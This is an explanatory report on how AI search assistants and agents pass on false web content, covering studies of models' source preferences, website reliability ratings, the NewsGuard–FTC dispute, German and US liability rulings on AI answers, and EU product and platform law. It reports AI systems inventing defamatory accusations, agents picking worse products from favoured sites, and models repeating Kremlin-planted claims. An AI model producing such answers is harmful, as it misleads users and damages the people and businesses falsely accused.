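Telling the models to assess sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In one small model, Gemma 3 4B, training combined with a prompt about credibility removed up to 79 percent of the repetition effect and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preference.

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models on real news and found that the outlet's name could matter more than the article. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the models' choices tended to follow the names, so they picked a right-leaning outlet's article more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the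 models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the skew.

Some of these preferences are sensible, such as choosing the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time for papers on health and 19 percent of the time for papers on computer vision. Other preferences are hard to justify. Models often gave an outlet different credit depending on whether its age was given in years or as the equivalent founding year.

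In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Song, Park and colleagues tested 12 agents on 4,822 requests to find products, hotels and academic papers on the live web. They compared items that met the same requirements and moved each item through every position in the results, so neither quality nor position could explain the choices. Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer.

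These preferences can leave users with a worse result. The researchers also paired items where one met all the same requirements as the other except for one. If the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from a website the model avoided, the agent chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. With the websites the other way round, it did so 2 percent of the time, and with two neutral websites 19 percent. (These are medians, and they leave out cases where the agent chose both items or neither.)

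Some of that 68 percent may be less irrational than it looks. A language model used each item's title and a short extract to judge whether the item met the requirements, and these often leave out details. If a hotel's extract doesn't give a price, an agent might reasonably guess it from what it knows about the booking site. But the name itself also affected selection. When Song and colleagues swapped the website names on a pair of equally good items, every model was more likely to select an item under the preferred name, by 2.5 to 65 percentage points.

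Researchers also trained three models to choose the better of two products, using examples in which an invented shop supplied the better one 80 percent of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time even when both products were equally good. When each shop supplied the better product half the time, no preference appeared. A model may therefore pick up an unintended source preference during training, and more balanced examples can remove it, as they did for the models' existing preference for Amazon.

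When a price was missing, supplying the same price for both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points. An instruction saying that the website had no bearing on the price changed almost nothing. Bronder similarly found that a way to check a claim helped far more than a warning about it.

A developer who adds ratings of source trust to a search system should allow for the model's existing preferences among sources. If the system ranks a government page first because of its source, and the model then gives the page extra weight for the same reason, the source's reputation counts twice.

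### Whether outside raters agree

Several organizations already rate websites, so developers don't have to invent their own priors. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 sites. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters mostly agreed on which sites were better, with Reuters near the top and Infowars near the bottom.

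The raters agreed less on where to draw a line. NewsGuard treats a site scoring below 60 out of 100 as generally failing to meet basic standards. The same cut-off would fail 80 percent of the sites in a set rated by professional fact-checkers, but 29 percent of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Much of this gap exists because the fact-checkers' set contains mostly poor sites, but raters also place the same site on different sides of the cut-off. Fox News scored 57 from NewsGuard and 61 from Ad Fontes. The left-wing site Common Dreams scored 75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 3 from the fact-checkers. A block list with a cut-off of 60 would therefore depend heavily on whose ratings the developer had bought, whereas a ranking that used the scores as weights would be less sensitive to small differences.

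Agreement among raters should count for less, just as agreement among newspapers should. Raters who rely on the same fact-checks or share a political outlook will tend to agree even when they are wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings, as they did, can't remove a bias that all the ratings share.

A rating of this kind mostly measures a site's practices, not the truth of any one statement. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists NewsGuard's criteria and their points, including 22 for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for regularly correcting errors, and 7.5 for disclosing ownership and financing. A site could lose the 22 points for repeatedly publishing false content and still score 78 out of 100, though it would probably lose points elsewhere too.

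### Scores beside ChatGPT's sources

NewsGuard's browser extension, which has worked inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026, puts a score next to each source the chatbot cites. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to proceed with maximum caution. NewsGuard's announcement doesn't describe any arrangement with OpenAI or Google.

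The extension adds the scores to a finished answer, so they can't change what the chatbot retrieved or wrote. They might make a reader more careful, and Lin and colleagues cite research in which quality labels on social media posts discouraged people from sharing false claims. The announcement gives no evidence that people who see the scores are better informed as a result. According to the announcement, leading chatbots repeat false claims 28.79 percent of the time when asked about controversial news, but that figure doesn't measure the extension's effect.

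There is little evidence that ratings make the answers more accurate. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon measured which documents the system retrieved, not what a model then wrote, and the Icelandic study's test of its trusted-site list measured citations rather than accuracy. Good sources probably help on average, although the chatbot with the best sources in Forum AI's test was far from the most accurate.

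### The dispute over NewsGuard

A government that disagrees with a company's ratings can make them harder to sell. On May 20, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded extensive records from NewsGuard, including its methods, journalistic materials and the identities of the sites it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and then sued in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

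The FTC's case mainly concerns advertising. It accuses the largest advertising agencies of colluding since 2018 on a common "brand safety" standard that could make websites with supposed misinformation ineligible for advertising. It argues that agencies in a competitive market would have offered advertisers different standards. According to the FTC's summary, the complaint alleges that firms like NewsGuard used the misinformation designation to cut off money to disfavoured political viewpoints. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also said that NewsGuard seems to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass.

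NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical, that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores, and that the government is violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its journalism. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* agrees, citing a Supreme Court ruling that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce third parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) groups the case with the Trump administration's disputes with the Associated Press, CBS and other news organizations.

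The FTC dropped its demand for records on April 16, 2026, because three advertising agencies had agreed to a settlement that, in its view, resolved the matter. A fourth, Havas, settled later, and the FTC now has similar orders covering all six of the largest agencies. The orders bar the agencies from setting common brand-safety standards or steering advertising by political criteria. NewsGuard considers the orders worse than the original demand because they keep it from selling ratings to the agencies. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions for now, saying NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that an appeals panel has since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered.

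The agencies settled without a trial, and a biased rating can be lawful speech, so neither the settlements nor the free-speech argument establishes whether the ratings are biased. The comparison by Lin and colleagues is more relevant. Other raters gave Fox News much the same score as NewsGuard did, so that score at least is not peculiar to one company. The combined ratings also put the left-wing Daily Kos at 41 out of 100, below Fox News at 53. But the comparison can't detect a bias that all the raters share. A better test would have people of different political views check a random sample of each outlet's articles without knowing which outlet published them.

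The orders apply to advertising agencies, not AI companies, but an AI company that built one rater's scores into its search could reasonably worry about attracting similar attention.

### Newcomers and established outlets

Another objection is that ratings protect outlets that are already well known. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors, an unknown source gets 0.35, less than the 0.40 for a user's post. A new local newspaper would therefore start below a forum post. Fewer assistants would cite it, so fewer readers would find it, and it would have less chance to build a reputation that a rater could notice. Song and colleagues warn of a similar loop in training, where models that learn from agents' past choices could favour the same websites even more strongly.

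Schuster and colleagues add that interest groups can capture institutions, and that people with little power are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the official account is. For example, the forum member whose socket melted may know about the danger before the safety agency does.

NewsGuard also has a commercial stake in who counts as reliable. In June 2026 it launched a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted, and pays the publishers it cites, according to its launch announcement. Publishers outside that group can't be cited or paid, however good their reporting.

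However, ignoring reputation would help dishonest newcomers, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, at least as much as honest ones. Models also favour well-known names even without ratings, and those preferences are harder to inspect or contest than a published score. A small outlet can read NewsGuard's criteria and start disclosing its owners or correcting its errors, but it has no comparable way to find out why a model passes over it.

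A search system could reduce the disadvantage to unrated sources by treating them differently from unreliable ones. It could start with moderate rather than low trust in an unknown newspaper and rely more on evidence in the article, such as named sources or details that no earlier report had. This would also let in more bad pages, so it suits a question about a council meeting better than one about drug doses.

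## Who is liable for an answer built from other people's content

Provenance checks and source ratings can reduce false answers, but some will still reach users. When one causes harm, a court may have to decide who must withdraw it or pay compensation. The person who wrote the original post is often anonymous, which leaves the platform that hosted the post and the company whose assistant repeated it.

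Most of the lawsuits so far are about harm to reputation. The false post about the space heater could get someone hurt, but it harms nobody's reputation. Suppose instead that another forum member falsely accuses a heating shop called Baker's of selling recalled heaters with the labels scraped off. An assistant repeats the accusation, and Baker's loses customers.

### Host, search engine, publisher or product maker

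Baker's chances against the assistant's provider depend largely on which of four legal roles a court gives that company.

A host, such as the forum, stores what other people write. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts promptly once it finds out.

A search engine helps people find pages that others wrote. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a search company does not have to act until someone specifically notifies it of an obvious legal violation. The judges reasoned that people need search engines to make use of the internet, and that a duty to check every page could put search companies out of business.

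A publisher is legally responsible for its own statements and for other people's statements that it adopts as its own. A newspaper that prints the accusation against Baker's usually can't defend itself by pointing out that a reader made it first.

A product maker is liable for injuries and some other kinds of damage that its defective products cause, even if nobody at the company was careless.

One company can have several of these roles at once. A single page of Google results may contain reviews that Google hosts, links to other sites and an AI answer. The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine brings regulatory duties, but a court still has to decide who made a particular false statement.

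### The Munich publishers

On January 20, 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", produced an AI Overview that began with "yes". The overview described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. Google's autocomplete suggests the German word for "scam" to people who type the shop's name.

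The Munich regional court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies that the overview associated with it (LG München I, 2026). The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business and didn't mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they also used. A search on February 10 still brought up much the same claims. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other business.

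On May 28, the court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, so Google could not rely on the protection for hosts or on the lighter duties of search engines. The order does not depend on fault, because German law lets people stop this kind of harm even if whoever causes it was not careless. The case was only about stopping the claims, and damages would normally require proof that Google had been at least negligent.

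The judgment is a preliminary injunction and isn't final. *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said on June 12 that it planned to appeal. No appeal decision has been reported so far.

### Five other German decisions

Other German courts have considered AI answers under several different laws.

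| Court and date | Service | Complaint | Area of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 10, 2025 | Google AI Overviews | Surgeons objected to a text about a medical procedure | Competition law | Rejected |
| Hamburg, September 23, 2025 | Grok | The chatbot made up a claim about an organization | Personality rights | Injunction |
| Hamm, May 12, 2026 | A clinic's chatbot | The chatbot gave doctors titles they didn't hold | Unfair competition | Clinic liable |
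| Munich, May 28, 2026 | Google AI Overviews | The overview linked publishers to scams | Company personality rights | Injunction |
| Berlin, June 1, 2026 | Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | The texts listed imitations of branded perfumes | Trade marks, unfair competition | Rejected |
| Aachen, September 24, 2026 | Google AI Mode | The answer confused two professors | Personality rights | Injunction |

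The surgeons in Frankfurt lost because the court found that Google's AI overview was not false when read in full, according to PPC Land. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that a false AI text can count as an obstacle to competition, which lets companies use antitrust law.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions as reaching the same result under different statutes. That fairly describes who was responsible for the text, but the cases differ in how much the defendant could have known.

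The Hamm clinic's website chatbot called its two managing directors specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither held that title (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot was a third party. A company knows its own staff and can fairly easily correct what its chatbot tells customers about them, but Google has no such knowledge of every shop and surgeon on the web. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and the judgment was still not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Federal Court of Justice may therefore consider a clinic's chatbot before it considers a search engine's.

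The main decision in the other direction is LG Berlin II (2026). A company that sells branded perfumes objected that Google's AI texts named its brands in lists of cheaper imitations. The court described the AI texts as merely a new format for search results. It held that a reasonably attentive user expects a summary of other people's pages and doesn't take the text for Google's own content.

The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* treats this as the opposite of the Munich ruling, and the two rulings do reach opposite conclusions about whose words the overviews are. But the trade mark claim depended on whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, a narrower question than who made a statement. The perfume company also expressly told the court that its case was not about any failure by Google to act after a warning. The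 decision therefore leaves open what would happen if the text were false and Google had ignored a complaint.

### Can the provider check, and can the reader?

The argument for holding the provider liable is that the answer is the provider's own statement, that the provider can compare it with the sources, and that readers can't be expected to do so themselves.

The Munich court had good grounds for calling the overview Google's own statement. The AI answered the question with a "yes", grouped the accusations under headings that no source used, and added advice. Only Google can change how the system does this. The Berlin judges objected that the content depends on what other people have published, and that Google has no influence over which sources the system uses. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 account of limiting satire and user-generated content in AI Overviews.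 But the judges had to work with what the parties had presented, and the perfume company had not shown that Google favoured its advertisers' pages.

Nobody at Google approves each sentence, but that alone is a weak defence. An employer can also be liable for sentences it never read, such as those an employee writes to customers.

The lack of a human author counted against Google on free speech. The court classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. But it gave that protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody held it, and because the facts behind it were untrue.

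Comparing the overview with its sources would have caught the worst error in the Munich case, since the law firm's article never mentions the publisher. But applying this check to every answer could remove many correct ones. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which AI Overviews were correct 91 percent of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56 percent of the correct answers. If Google suppressed every answer that its links didn't support, it would lose correct answers amounting to about half of all its answers (0.91 × 0.56 = 51 percent). Checking only damaging statements about a named person or business would remove far fewer correct answers.

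A complaint makes checking easier because it identifies the sentence and the alleged mistake. Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the Aachen case began on August 28, when a colleague told a doctor what Google's AI Mode said about him. It attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several labour-court cases, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. It also failed to act on a lawyer's letter of September 15, and the court issued its order on September 24.

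The Aachen judges held that Google could have given the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. That was probably true in this case, which involved a mix-up between two professors, but asking the AI is a poor method in general. Someone who really had been convicted of a crime could send the same complaint, and a model that tends to agree with people might clear them too. Searching for independent evidence would be a better test.

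The Munich court did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google's legal position is therefore clearly worse after it has ignored a complaint, while its duties before a complaint are less certain.

Google also argued in Munich that people know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can open the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, whose publisher is liable for a headline even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if readers had to check every link. The finding that people click through less often after seeing an AI summary supports the court's reasoning.

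In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia judge gave more weight to warnings. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon confirmed that this answer was wrong. A false answer would be much harder for a provider to defend if the user were searching for a shop and had no reason to doubt the result.

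### When the page itself is false

In Munich, the most damaging error came from the AI itself. An inherited failure requires a source that contains the false claim, such as the forum post about Baker's. Google told The Decoder that AI Overviews are designed to reflect the information on the web. A system that does this perfectly will still repeat the web's errors.

Much of the Munich reasoning is weaker in such a case. If the assistant faithfully summarizes the post about Baker's, a reader who compares the summary with the source will find the same accusation and may come away more convinced. The court also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the linked pages had never made the statement. Here, Baker's could sue the forum member if it could identify them.

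Other parts of the reasoning still apply. The assistant wrote the accusation in its own words, few readers will check it, and the assistant offers a service people can do without.

In a less well-known part of the judgment, the court held that Google had adopted even those banned claims that may have come from real customer reviews. These included claims that the publisher demanded money from people who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content they had bought, and ignored their letters. Google submitted reviews containing complaints of this kind, but the court held that it had adopted the claims because it had used the reviews to write new statements that did not appear there in the same words.

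Under German law, someone who makes a seriously damaging factual claim generally has to show that it is true. The court didn't find that the reviews were false, but Google's only evidence for its claim was reviews by unknown people. The court observed elsewhere in the judgment that review sites don't check whether reviews are true unless someone notifies them of a violation, so the reviews were weak evidence. Because the law doesn't require platforms to check every post in advance, their content was riskier for Google to repeat.

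The court decided some of the claims on the burden of proof. The overview also said that the publisher worked with a debt-collection company. The court considered this statement too harmless to shift the burden to Google, and refused to ban it because the publishers had not shown that it was untrue.

The ruling therefore seems to cover a faithful paraphrase of a false accusation, at least once the victim has complained. It may also cover true accusations. If Baker's really had scraped off the labels, but the assistant's only evidence was a pseudonymous post, its provider might be unable to prove the claim and would have a reason to remove the warning. Such a rule would reduce false accusations but could also hide accurate complaints.

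### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, a 1996 provision called Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The forum is therefore not liable for the post about Baker's. Since a 1997 decision involving the internet company AOL, courts have generally applied this protection even after a service learns that a post is false.

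The protection doesn't cover information that the service is responsible for creating or developing, "in whole or in part". A federal appeals court explained this limit in 2008 in a case against Roommates.com, a site for people looking for shared housing. The site required users to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, and used the answers to match people with homes. It lost its protection for these questions because it had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination in the listings, but remained protected for what users wrote in an open comment box.

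Two search cases show how far a company can change other people's content and still be protected from liability. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google result placed words from a child-indecency case next to the name of a man whose unrelated case came next in the same document. This made the man look like an offender, but the court protected Google because the words were not its own. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), legitimate locksmiths complained that search companies had turned scam locksmiths' addresses into pins on a map. The court protected the search companies because the scammers had supplied the false locations and the companies had only displayed them in a different form.

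The locksmith case is probably the best precedent for an assistant that faithfully summarizes a false page. The company could argue that the forum member supplied everything unlawful about the sentence and that the AI changed only its form. But a language model writes new sentences, and the law's definition of a content provider includes anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the two politicians who wrote Section 230, have said they don't think it protects generative AI, though their view doesn't bind the courts.

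In Bouck v. Meta, investors who say they lost money through scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram argue that Meta's own advertising tools helped produce the ads. Under the Roommates.com test, it matters whether Meta only sold the scammers advertising space or also helped them write the ads.

The two best-known defamation cases against Google concern statements that seem to have come from the AI itself. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025 because Google's AI had falsely accused him of sexual assault and of having a link to a white supremacist, among other things. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, Claims Journal reports. She wrote that it opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but applied ordinary defamation rules at this stage. The Claims Journal article doesn't mention Section 230.

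The refusal means only that Starbuck's lawsuit may continue. He also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, a claim he says came from the chatbot. The judge thought this theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence, since that could be made up too. As a public figure, Starbuck will also have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

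Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 because Google's AI had described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land. There is no reported ruling on whether Google is liable. An ordinary business generally has to prove less about the defendant's state of mind than a public figure does, so Wolf River may have the easier case. But if the error came from the AI, a ruling for either plaintiff would not settle who is liable when the source itself is false.

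The legal effect of a complaint also depends on how Section 230 applies. If an AI answer is Google's own statement, a complaint can help prove that Google knew the answer was false when it later repeated it. If the answer counts as someone else's information, Google may be able to ignore the complaint without losing its protection.

### Quotation, paraphrase and synthesis

An assistant can pass on the accusation against Baker's in several ways. In the last row of this table, it combines the forum post with a news report about another shop's fine. No court has ruled on these exact examples, so the legal columns are estimates.

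| Form | Answer | Section 230 | Munich reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A forum member wrote, "Baker's scrapes the labels off recalled heaters." | Probably protected | Probably like a search result |
| Paraphrase | Baker's removes the labels from recalled heaters and sells them. | Disputed | Probably the provider's own statement |
| Synthesis | Baker's paid a fine for selling recalled heaters with the labels removed. | Probably not protected | The provider's own statement |

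The quotation is the safest for the provider because it shows who made the claim and adds nothing to it, but it still carries some risk. An assistant that introduces the quotation with "Yes, Baker's is dishonest" has endorsed it, and in Germany even a plain search result can oblige the provider to act once it is notified of an obvious violation.

A paraphrase is safer if it keeps the original writer's doubts. Suppose the forum member had written, "I heard Baker's might be scraping labels off." The paraphrase in the table would state this rumour as fact. Under the Roommates.com test, Baker's could argue that the assistant had contributed the certainty that made the sentence defamatory. Since chatbots tend to drop words like "might", this could happen often.

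A lost warning label is harder to classify. If the moderators had labeled the post as misleading and the assistant left the label out, the false words would still be the author's. But Baker's could argue that forum readers saw the accusation with a warning, and that the assistant created a more damaging version by leaving it out. This argument seems stronger if the assistant received the label and omitted it. If the label never reached the assistant, the provider would still have to explain why it built a system that couldn't receive one.

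A synthesized answer is most like the Munich overview. Each source may be accurate, and the false statement exists only because the AI combined them. The protection Google received in O'Kroley may not extend to such an answer. Google had also placed two unrelated things side by side, but its search result showed fragments of someone else's text, whereas the assistant's answer states a connection in a complete sentence.

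The German law firm SKW Schwarz similarly concludes from the Munich and Berlin decisions that if people understand an output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the content itself. Companies could respond by quoting more and summarizing less. That would help readers see where a claim comes from, but Baker's can still lose customers over a false accusation in quotation marks.

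### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Defamation law doesn't help someone who relies on the false heater post and has a fire. That person might turn to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including cloud software, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They can't claim for property or data they use only for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so it would not help Baker's recover its lost sales.

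If the heater sets fire to the living room, the directive covers the damage, and the assistant counts as a product because it is software. It is harder to say whether a false answer makes the assistant defective. The directive's recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, exclude information from the definition of a product, including the contents of media files and e-books.

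The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the old rules in the KRONE case of 2021. An Austrian newspaper column recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the newspaper's physical characteristics.

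The heater answer differs from the horseradish column, although an assistant's provider could argue that they are alike. An assistant's software selects the sources and writes the answer, whereas a newspaper is the same object whatever its columnist writes. If the assistant retrieved the official recall notice and a faulty filter dropped it, the wrong answer would result from a fault in the software.

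An American appeals court considered a similar distinction in 1991, in a case about an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Two readers had relied on it to pick wild mushrooms and then needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. An AI assistant resembles both the book and the charts in some ways.

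A true inherited failure is the hardest case for the injured person, because the software works as designed. It finds the forum post and summarizes it accurately. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The injured person could argue that people are entitled to expect an assistant to check an official recall list before it calls a heater safe. That seems reasonable where such a list exists and is easy to search, but less so for a rare combination of supplements on which nobody has published anything reliable.

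The directive would help the victim. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The provider of a defective assistant also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the forum member who wrote the post.

These rules may apply more easily to agents, because agents do more than supply information. If an agent installs a malicious skill that wipes someone's family photos, the lost data qualifies as damage, and installing a skill has little in common with publishing a newspaper column. If the skill empties a bank account instead, the loss may count as purely financial and fall outside the directive.

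### Claims against the upstream platform

Baker's can report the post to the forum. In the EU, a forum that learns a post is illegal and still leaves it up can lose its protection as a host. In the United States, Section 230 would usually protect the forum even then. Removing the post from the forum doesn't remove the copies in search indexes, so Baker's may have to complain separately to each company whose assistant repeats the claim.

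A lawsuit over poor moderation in general would be much harder to win. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to monitor everything people post, so missing one bad post is not in itself a violation. The Act lets "recipients" of a service seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties, such as ignoring a valid notice, but someone who asked an assistant about the heater and never opened the forum may not count as a recipient of the forum's service.

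If the moderators labelled the post but the assistant's answer omitted the label, Baker's would have an even weaker case against the forum.

A marketplace for skills may be more exposed to liability, because it distributes software. Under the product liability directive, an online marketplace can be liable if it leads consumers to believe it supplies the product itself and nobody can identify a manufacturer or importer in the EU. The malicious skills on ClawHub came from accounts whose real owners would be hard to trace. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which could exclude many skills.

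An assistant's provider might also want to recover its losses from the platform that supplied the content. If it has a licence, it could try to negotiate a promise that the platform will report removals promptly, and claim compensation if the platform fails to. But a platform is unlikely to guarantee that millions of posts by strangers are true. A provider that crawled the page without a licence normally has no such contract.

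If US courts decide that Section 230 protects the assistant's provider as well as the forum, Baker's could have no company to sue over a faithful paraphrase. It would then have to pursue the forum member. A court can order the forum to hand over its records on the account, but for a throwaway account those may contain only an abandoned email address.

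## Where controls should sit

If a court makes an assistant's provider compensate Baker's, the money arrives after the customers have left. Several people and companies had a chance to stop the false accusation earlier, possibly including a business that deploys someone else's assistant, such as a hardware shop with a chatbot on its website.

| Who | What they can know | What they can do | Main cost | What goes wrong if they act alone |
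|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The post, its author's history, other users' reports | Remove, label or demote the post | Moderators' time, wrongful removals | Copies elsewhere stay in use |
| Index or search supplier | When a page changed, which sites carry the same text | Drop, demote or refetch the page | More crawling, lost good pages | The assistant finds the claim through another supplier or learned it in training |
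| Assistant's developer | The question, the retrieved pages, the answer | Compare sources, check official records, express doubt | Slower and more expensive answers | The developer has to guess what the moderators decided |
| Deploying business | Its own products, staff and customers | Limit the sources, require approval for actions | Set-up and upkeep | Only its own customers benefit |
| User | Their own situation and what is at stake | Open the sources, look elsewhere | Time spent on every question | The user can't see what the assistant left out |

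The forum's moderators know most about the post and the developer knows most about the answer, but neither has the other's information. Moderators can't tell that an assistant has started repeating a three-year-old post 200 times a day, and the developer can't tell that forum members have reported the author nine times.

The hardware shop has an easier job than either. Its customers don't need advice from strangers, so it could limit its chatbot to manufacturers' pages and official recall lists, although this wouldn't help people who ask ChatGPT.

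### The cheapest place to prevent harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By this principle, the duty to prevent a bad answer belongs to whoever can do so with the least expense and loss of good content combined.

The principle is a strong reason not to leave the job to users. If 200 people a day ask about the heater and each spends two minutes finding the official recall notice, together they spend almost seven hours a day on one product. A developer could build a search of official recall lists once, and it would cover every product on them. Users are still the people who can most easily check facts about themselves, such as which model of heater they own.

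Which company can most easily prevent the harm depends on which part of the harm is at issue. In the earlier invented example, the assistant repeated the heater post in 390 answers. Only the forum could have prevented 240 of those, by removing the post on day two instead of day ten. Another 120 depended on the companies holding stored copies, which alone could have deleted them as soon as the post disappeared. With both measures, the assistant would still have repeated the post in 30 answers.

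So the principle divides the work among several companies. Dividing it precisely would require figures that companies seldom publish, such as what it costs a search company to recheck a page on request.

When a harmful page has no moderator, controls can't sit with the forum. Germain did not intend to remove his hot-dog article while his experiment was running, and whoever runs the Kalamazoo Beacon presumably wants chatbots to cite it. The next candidates are the search supplier and the developer, who know less about the page than a good moderator would but can at least block the site.

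Blocking sites from search results may not achieve much. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which compiles lists of sites for advertisers to avoid, commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, reported in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The questions concerned claims promoted by Kremlin-aligned sites and hardly covered by mainstream news. Each model repeated the claim in about 70 percent of 128 answers. The researchers then gave Claude a block list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it, but about a third of the answers agreed with the claim either way (10 and 13 of 34).

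The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, GDI had suggested that such a list might be a solution, so it had little reason to understate a success. Sites that weren't blocked probably carried the claims too.

The two models differed more in how they presented what they found. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened, Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to presenting the capture as settled fact. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Mistral.

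A developer can train an assistant to point out when all its sources have the same origin, and can test whether it does. Nobody else in the chain sees both the sources and the answer, so the developer should have the main responsibility where no platform moderates.

### Two ends of one chain under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and Reddit a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act. Both categories are for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and they carry the Act's strictest duties. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature, according to Search Engine Journal, and Reddit's figure is 57.2 million, according to PPC Land (2026). A false post can now spread from Reddit to ChatGPT with both services in the Act's strictest tier.

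The extra duties do not start until January 2027, four months after notification, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The services will then have to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks that they and their algorithms create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, children and users' health.

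Each company must also have an independent audit every year, publish a record of its advertisements and give data to approved researchers. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its global annual revenue.

These duties concern risks across a whole service, so one false answer about a heater is not a violation. They also don't expressly require Reddit to tell OpenAI what its moderators removed, or OpenAI to find out. Each company could write a respectable assessment of its own service while warning labels were still being lost between the two. The Commission supervises both companies, working with the Irish regulator on ChatGPT and the Dutch regulator on Reddit. It could ask each company what happens to a moderation signal when a post leaves Reddit.

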